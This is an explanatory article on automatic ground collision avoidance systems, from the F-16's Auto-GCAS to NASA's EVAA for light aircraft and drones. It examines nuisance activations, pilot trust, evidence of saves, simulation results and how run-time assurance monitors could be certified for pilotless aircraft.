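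By the second year, Lyons recorded growing concern about a new source of nuisance, which he does not describe. The problem remained in the third year, when trust was at its highest and a fix was on the way. Lyons notes that pilots understood the problem, could predict it and had some control over the system's behaviour. This is evidence against a strict reading of Skoog's rule, that pilots accept takeovers only if the system never intervenes without cause. The squadrons apparently tolerated some needless interruptions once they knew when to expect them and had seen the system save people.

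The activation rates suggest that fly-ups were far more common than saves. If the third-year figure of 34 percent refers to the 77 pilots surveyed, about 26 of them had experienced a fly-up, more than twice the number of pilots the system has been credited with saving in the whole fleet. The other activations were not necessarily nuisances, because some pilots may have triggered one deliberately and others may have been a fraction of a second from pulling up themselves. Without a breakdown of the activations, nobody can tell how close the system came to being nuisance-free in service.

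### Flying lower with a safety net

Pilots can also trust Auto-GCAS too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who believes it will always save him may fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly as they had before.

Three of the 15 test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that having the system would change how pilots fly. Two of the three had long experience with it and had been able to watch other pilots. One said he had flown lower and more comfortably because of it.

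The chevrons worried the researchers most because they continuously show a pilot how close he is to the last safe moment. Some test pilots supported them, saying they let a pilot recover on his own before the automation intervenes. Others feared that pilots would use them to judge how much closer to the ground they could go. Pilots who test equipment during development generally wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who test whether it suits combat units wanted them on.

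Interviews by Ho and colleagues also suggested that the chevrons could change how pilots fly on operations. By the third year of the field study, squadrons had made them part of strafing training and operations. A pilot might use them to break off an attack earlier, which would make strafing safer, or to get closer before pulling out. To test which happens, Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment comparing the altitudes of pilots who had chevrons with those of pilots who did not. So far, the evidence that pilots fly lower with chevrons consists of one pilot's account of his own flying and what others expected.

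While Auto-GCAS is on, pilots would have to overtrust it severely to cancel its benefit. If it stops 98 percent of impending collisions, pilots would have to get into 50 times as many (1 ÷ 0.02) to crash as often as they did without it. If it stops 90 percent, they would have to get into 10 times as many. But pilots could carry the habit of flying lower over to flights on which the system is off, on standby or not installed, where even a modest increase in risk would cause more deaths.

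### Saves and losses

Two F-16 pilots died in CFIT crashes as the installation began. Air Force Magazine reports that one crashed into the Gulf of Mexico on 6 November 2014 after becoming disoriented during an intercept. The other lost his bearings on a landing approach in the Middle East on 1 December. A pilot whom Auto-GCAS saved soon after knew both men and wrote that the system might have prevented their deaths if the Air Force had introduced it earlier.

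The system's first save also came that November, during a steep strafing attack, and a second followed within two months. Brill and colleagues counted four confirmed saves by May 2017. Skoog's slides listed nine lives saved by early 2020. In May 2020 Lockheed Martin, in a post reproduced by Defence Blog, counted 10 pilots and nine aircraft saved, and a year later Aviation Week counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an undated total of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The last three counts each include one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one save involved a two-seat F-16; Lyons mentions that the system once saved a student and an instructor together.

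The case of the unconscious student is stronger evidence than the first save, because the student could not have recovered by himself in time. The pilot in the first save was awake and helped, pulling 7 g instead of the automatic 5, and levelled out roughly 1,300 feet higher than he would have with the system alone. He might conceivably have noticed the danger and escaped without the system, though he had not begun to pull when it took over.

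None of these counts comes with a list of crashes in equipped F-16s, including any in which the system was off or could not help, so they do not establish that no F-16 with Auto-GCAS has had a CFIT crash. Even 11 successes without a failure would not confirm the 98 percent protection rate that the designers intended, because a system that stopped only 76 percent of impending collisions would still have about a 5 percent chance of preventing 11 in a row (0.76^11).

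The services have nonetheless kept adding the system to more aircraft. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s carried it. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives June 2019 as the planned start on the F-35, although Air Force Magazine had earlier expected it around 2024. In November 2025 the US Navy asked industry for a software update to help bring the system to its F/A-18E/F fighters and EA-18G electronic warfare aircraft, according to AIAA, a professional society for aerospace engineers. These decisions show that commanders value the protection, but they are weaker evidence of what pilots think, because pilots do not choose what their aircraft carry.

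Researchers cannot tell from the number of saves alone how much the absence of nuisance contributed. That number depends on how many collisions threaten, how often the system is on, and how many collisions it prevents when it is on. Skoog's argument is about how often the system is on. To test his argument, researchers would need to compare how much of the time pilots leave Auto-GCAS on with how much of the time they would leave on a version that interrupted them more. No study has compared two such versions.

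The F-22 might offer a rough comparison, because its programme office kept the automatic recovery but replaced the terrain scan with a preset altitude, the kind of trigger the F-16 team had rejected. The field study included about 70 F-22 pilots, but Lyons reports only the F-16 results.

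## Applying the rule to light aircraft and pilotless aircraft

A light aircraft cannot pull 5 g to escape the ground as an F-16 does. LeClair and colleagues note that certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g, so a pull-up alone would have to begin so early that it would be a nuisance. Skoog's team at NASA therefore let the system turn away from high ground as well as climb over it.

### Left, right or straight ahead

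Slow aircraft climb poorly but turn tightly. FAA VAIL Project explains that their systems therefore choose among at least three escape maneuvers: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn.

Suppose a light aircraft is flying at 90 knots (46 m a second) towards a long ridge whose top is 100 m above it. If it climbs at 700 feet a minute, it needs 28 seconds and about 1,300 m to get over the top. A turn at 30 degrees of bank has a radius of speed² ÷ (g × tan 30°), or about 380 m, so the aircraft can start its turn that close to the ridge. Ignoring the time it takes to roll into the turn, the system can wait 20 seconds longer to intervene than if it could only climb.

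Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) explain in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* that the software keeps predicting all three escape paths and rules out any that would pass too close to the ground. The system takes over only when it is about to lose the last usable path, and then flies that path. Early flight tests led LeClair and colleagues to think that a system with several escape paths might keep nuisance low with much less g than engineers had expected.

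NASA also put the method into a phone app that guides the pilot but does not take control. A writer for Plane & Pilot tried it in a simulator on a black night. Three green arrows appeared as the aircraft neared high ground. The right-hand arrow turned yellow and then became a red X, and the straight-ahead arrow soon did the same, so the app guided the writer through a climbing left turn. Flying the same route in daylight without the app, the writer did not know there was a way out to the left, tried to climb straight ahead and stalled.

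Skoog told the magazine that even a version that only warns brings "about a 50% improvement in accident rates", but the article gives no basis for the figure. General Aviation News' *NASA tests ground collision avoidance technology at Oshkosh* (2015) describes a simulator trial in which about 30 pilots each faced up to 14 scenarios. The trial was mainly meant to refine the app's sounds and displays, and it could not have measured accident rates. Skoog said the technology would be ready for industry to license after a few refinements.

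His estimate can be reconciled with his case against warnings in fighters, because a light aircraft gives its pilot more time. The F-16's nuisance budget is 1.5 seconds, which is less than most pilots need to react. For a disoriented civilian pilot, LeClair and colleagues judged it acceptable for a system to act 4 to 10 seconds before the last chance to recover. If a warning came 4 seconds before that point, a pilot who took 2 seconds to respond would still have 2 seconds to spare. It would not help a pilot who was unconscious or too confused to follow it, so a benefit of about half is plausible, though still a guess.

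### The Tulsa evaluation

Researchers at the University of Tulsa evaluated an automatic version for the FAA. This version was a module of the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), NASA software in which Skoog's team combined several safety monitors. The evaluation was not fully independent, because Hook had worked with Skoog on EVAA and Skoog advised the Tulsa team.

To measure protection, the team simulated 64,493 flights of a Cessna 172, a common four-seat aircraft, over southern California. Starting points, speeds, bank angles and winds varied at random. One autopilot flew the aircraft towards the ground, and another flew the recovery when EVAA triggered it. EVAA triggered 49,804 recoveries, of which 771 ended in a crash, giving a protection rate of 98.45 percent. Many of the failures came at very low speed over mountains.

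In this figure, every recovery without a crash counts as a collision prevented. If half the recoveries had been unnecessary, the protection rate would be about 96.9 percent with the same 771 crashes. Most recoveries cleared the ground by more than the intended 50 feet, which suggests EVAA was acting early.

To measure nuisance activations, the team replayed real flights and recorded when EVAA would have taken over. The flight data came from position reports that aircraft broadcast about once a second. The data covered 8,241 flight segments by Cessna 172s around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles between January and April 2021, totaling 3,377 hours. EVAA would have activated 6,757 times, or about twice an hour. The team counted needless activations on 34.05 percent of the segments.

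Most of these activations happened near runways, often while pilots practised landing and taking off again without stopping. EVAA already suppressed activations inside rectangles drawn around known runways. This cut activations in the March data from 3,482 to 1,819, but aircraft lining up to land still set the system off just outside the rectangles. Hook and colleagues suggest suppressing activations within a set distance of any runway instead. Pilots would be interrupted less often but would lose protection over a larger area where they fly close to the ground.

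The replay has several weak points. The broadcasts do not include the aircraft's bank angle, which EVAA needs to predict an escape, so the team calculated it from changes in position and speed, ignoring wind. Position errors sometimes placed an aircraft beside the runway it was using. In fewer than 1 percent of cases, the recorded altitude dropped suddenly to almost zero. Some activations were warranted, including several during one pilot's practice emergency landings. Van Nuys traffic included a lot of training, so pilots who mostly cruise between airports would probably have fewer interruptions.

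These flaws make the 34 percent figure uncertain, but Hook and colleagues had good reason to call this version "quite nuisance-prone". The simulated recoveries also support that description, and they did not depend on reconstructed bank angles.

### Why rare danger makes false activations matter

Even a much better system would mostly interrupt pilots who were in no danger, because ground collisions are rare. LeClair and colleagues give a US baseline of 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in general aviation, which is mostly private and training flights. Hook and colleagues cite an estimate that ground collision avoidance could prevent up to 26.2 percent of fatal accidents. Multiplying the two gives about 0.26 preventable fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, or one in roughly 390,000 hours. A pilot who flies 100 hours a year would have one such accident every 3,900 years on average.

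| Needless activations | For a pilot flying 100 hours a year | For each preventable fatal accident |
|---|---|---|
| 2 an hour (Tulsa replay) | 200 a year | about 780,000 |
| 1 in 10 hours (proposed limit for continuous low flying in mountains) | 10 a year | about 39,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 hours (proposed goal for cruising over mountains) | 1 every 10 years | about 390 |

LeClair and colleagues proposed the limit and the goal in the last two rows. The table overstates the imbalance, because a system would also help some pilots who would have narrowly escaped without it. But even if useful activations were 100 times as common as preventable fatal accidents, a system that met the strictest goal would still produce about four needless activations for each useful one.

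Skoog's rule matters more in light aircraft than in fighters. F-16 pilots came to trust Auto-GCAS largely through stories of colleagues it had saved. Private pilots are far more scattered, and most may never meet anyone with such a story. They would judge the system almost entirely by its interruptions, and would not notice an improvement in protection from 98 to 99 percent.

### A better result in the air

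Blackbird Aerospace, a California company, tested another version of EVAA on a light aircraft for the FAA. It connected the software to a commercial autopilot and automatic throttle and flew 53 sorties totalling 61.3 hours. LeClair and colleagues, who worked for Blackbird, report little nuisance in cruise, at 500 feet above the ground and around airports. The system also avoided the ground when crews re-created real accidents.

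At the Tulsa rate, the crews would have had more than 120 nuisance activations. The difference may come from the software version, the use of real sensors, or how test pilots fly compared with students. LeClair and colleagues give no count of nuisance activations. Even with none, 61.3 hours would be enough to rule out only a rate above about one in 20 hours, with 95 percent confidence. The tests also exposed critical deficiencies in the software, which LeClair and colleagues leave to a separate technical report.

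Some activations met the existing standard for terrain warnings, but the test pilots still called them nuisances. LeClair and colleagues calculated that the standard allows a warning 31.5 seconds before the last chance to recover from a descent of 2,000 feet a minute. A manufacturer could therefore meet the standard and still sell a system that pilots switch off.

LeClair and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of unwanted activation. They class a nuisance activation as a minor failure, because the pilot does not have to act to stay safe. An erroneous activation has no obvious cause, or comes far too early because of a fault such as a bad terrain map. They class this as a major failure, or as hazardous if it could lead to a collision, which is most likely at night, in cloud or near the ground. They propose limiting hazardous activations to one in 10,000 hours near airports and one in 100,000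 hours en route. The pilot must also be able to disconnect the system.

By this definition, some of the activations in the Tulsa replay were worse than nuisances. Hook and colleagues acknowledge that an automatic turn or climb caused by a position error just above a runway could endanger a pilot. That danger falls under the first of the three ranked rules, to do no harm.

In July 2024, LeClair and colleagues wrote that there was not yet a complete method for showing that such a system met the FAA's rules for light aircraft. They thought applicants could put one together from existing rules for autopilots, terrain warnings and air-to-air collision avoidance. Regulators had already certified emergency systems that engage an autopilot without the pilot's command. The Tulsa evaluation, published in March 2025, still called for more tuning to reduce nuisance.

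### From a pilot to any complex system

Skoog treats Auto-GCAS as one case of a general design called run-time assurance. As he explained to Aviation Week, a monitor watches a safety boundary while a pilot or autonomous software flies the mission. If the aircraft is about to cross the boundary, the monitor takes over briefly and then returns control to the pilot or software.

The design appeals to engineers because they cannot test everything complex software might do, especially if it learns from data, but they can check a simple monitor much more thoroughly. In his slides, Skoog calls it a "deterministic safety net", meaning that the same inputs always produce the same response. Hook and Skoog write in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* that ASTM International, a standards organisation, set up a group to capture the EVAA concept and published an industry standard in October 2017.

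An autonomous aircraft carries complex software because simple software cannot plan a route or find an injured hiker. If the monitor took over often, its simple software would do much of the flying. This would be more than an annoyance, because the aircraft would do its job badly.

A pilotless aircraft must avoid other aircraft and forbidden airspace as well as the ground. Skoog warned that a single monitor covering all hazards would become as hard to certify as artificial intelligence, so EVAA has a separate monitor for each. Two monitors can conflict, for instance when the way out of a valley leads towards another aircraft. Each monitor calculates how bad the consequences would be if it did not get control, and a component that Skoog calls the "moral compass" gives control to the monitor with the worst predicted consequences. This component only compares numbers, so the moral judgements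 are in the weights, which a regulator or another authority would set as "rules of behavior".

There is little evidence that this works. Skoog reports in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* that a small drone flew in 2017 with monitors issuing conflicting commands to avoid terrain, a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle. The pandemic kept the team from completing flight tests of a later version. NASA says that in simulators, that version avoided mid-air collisions at a rate well above the standards then being considered for small drones.

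### Handing over the car keys

Skoog compares today's drones to a small child crossing a street. The parent holds the child's hand because the child does not know what could hurt it, and a remote pilot holds the drone's controls for the same reason. Years later, once the child has learned the rules and shown that it can follow them without supervision, the parent hands over the car keys and says, "Be back by 10." Skoog wants developers to put an autonomous aircraft through many hazardous situations, in simulators and in flight, until the data show that it follows its rules as reliably as a human would.

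The comparison with a parent handing a teenager the car keys rightly suggests that trust should follow demonstrated behaviour, but it leaves out the monitor. The parent trusts the teenager's judgement, whereas engineers use run-time assurance because they do not fully trust the complex software. A closer comparison would be a learner's car in which the instructor has a brake pedal. The tests have to show that the brake works whenever the driver fails, including in situations the testers did not think of.

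Returning control after a recovery also works differently without a pilot. The recovery may alert a distracted pilot to the danger, but faulty route-planning software may steer the aircraft straight back towards the same hill. EVAA's design includes a component that plans a new route in flight, which could prevent this if it has correct information.

### With nobody aboard to switch it off

Skoog's original argument depends on pilots being able to switch the system off, so much of it no longer applies when there is no pilot aboard. Interruptions would not annoy the software flying the aircraft. A remote pilot or the company operating the aircraft might still disable a system that kept spoiling deliveries, but a regulator could require them to leave it on.

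The 1.5-second criterion also loses its basis, since it came from the point at which F-16 test pilots felt uncomfortable. A delivery drone that climbs ten seconds earlier than necessary may lose only a little battery charge, which designers could accept in return for a larger safety margin. Waiting to act would still matter for a drone that has to fly close to the ground, and for any aircraft that might turn away from a hill into other traffic. How long the monitor should wait would depend on the mission and the surrounding hazards.

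EVAA's priorities partly reflect this change. Hook and colleagues rank human safety first, then avoiding property damage, then completing the mission. The fighter's three ranked rules put the pilot's mission above avoiding collisions, because a pilot flying low on purpose may know better than the computer. The two lists have different purposes, since the fighter's rules govern when to intervene and EVAA's priorities weigh one outcome against another. But without a pilot aboard, designers have much less reason to put the mission first. EVAA still waits, as the fighter's system does, until seconds before a collision would become unavoidable.

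The first rule, to do no harm, applies with or without a pilot. In a light aircraft, LeClair and colleagues rely on the pilot to disconnect the system if it takes over in error. An erroneous takeover may be more dangerous in a pilotless aircraft because nobody aboard can disconnect the system. Such an aircraft would need a remote pilot with a dependable link, or much stronger evidence that erroneous takeovers are rare.

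### What regulators and the public would need

Pilots show that they accept a system by leaving it on, but their approval cannot establish whether it prevents more collisions than it causes, which is what a regulator has to ask. LeClair and colleagues propose dividing the risk of collision with the system by the risk without it. A ratio below 1 means the system makes flying safer overall, even if it occasionally causes a crash. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, on which a safety system led to crashes, as the reason developers must look for the collisions a system might cause as well as those it prevents.

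Flight tests alone can hardly provide this evidence. To show with 95 percent confidence that dangerous takeovers happen less than once in 100,000 flight hours, a developer would need about 300,000 flight hours without one. LeClair and colleagues therefore think large-scale simulation is necessary, although its results depend on how well the simulated flights match real ones.

Some evidence still has to come from real airports. In the Tulsa replay, EVAA had most of its needless activations around airports. AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* describes FAA tests there of equipment that helps large pilotless aircraft avoid other traffic. A Reliable Robotics executive said such data were "nearly impossible to generate in a lab environment", according to AIN's *Reliable Completes Detect and Avoid Tests Near Airports* (2026). The equipment alerts a remote pilot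 and recommends a manoeuvre, so these tests do not show how an aircraft would perform without a remote pilot.

Public consent is a separate matter, as Skoog recognised when he asked whether society would be willing to accept an aircraft that had passed its tests. People living under a delivery route have not chosen to take part and cannot switch the system off. Graham Warwick, who interviewed him for Aviation Week, suggested that they might come to trust aircraft that visibly followed local rules, for example by staying away from schools. That may help, but people on the ground can only see the route and hear the noise; they cannot see the monitor working. When a monitor stops an unoccupied cargo drone from hitting a hill, there is no rescued pilot to describe what happened, so the public may hear about the system only after a crash.
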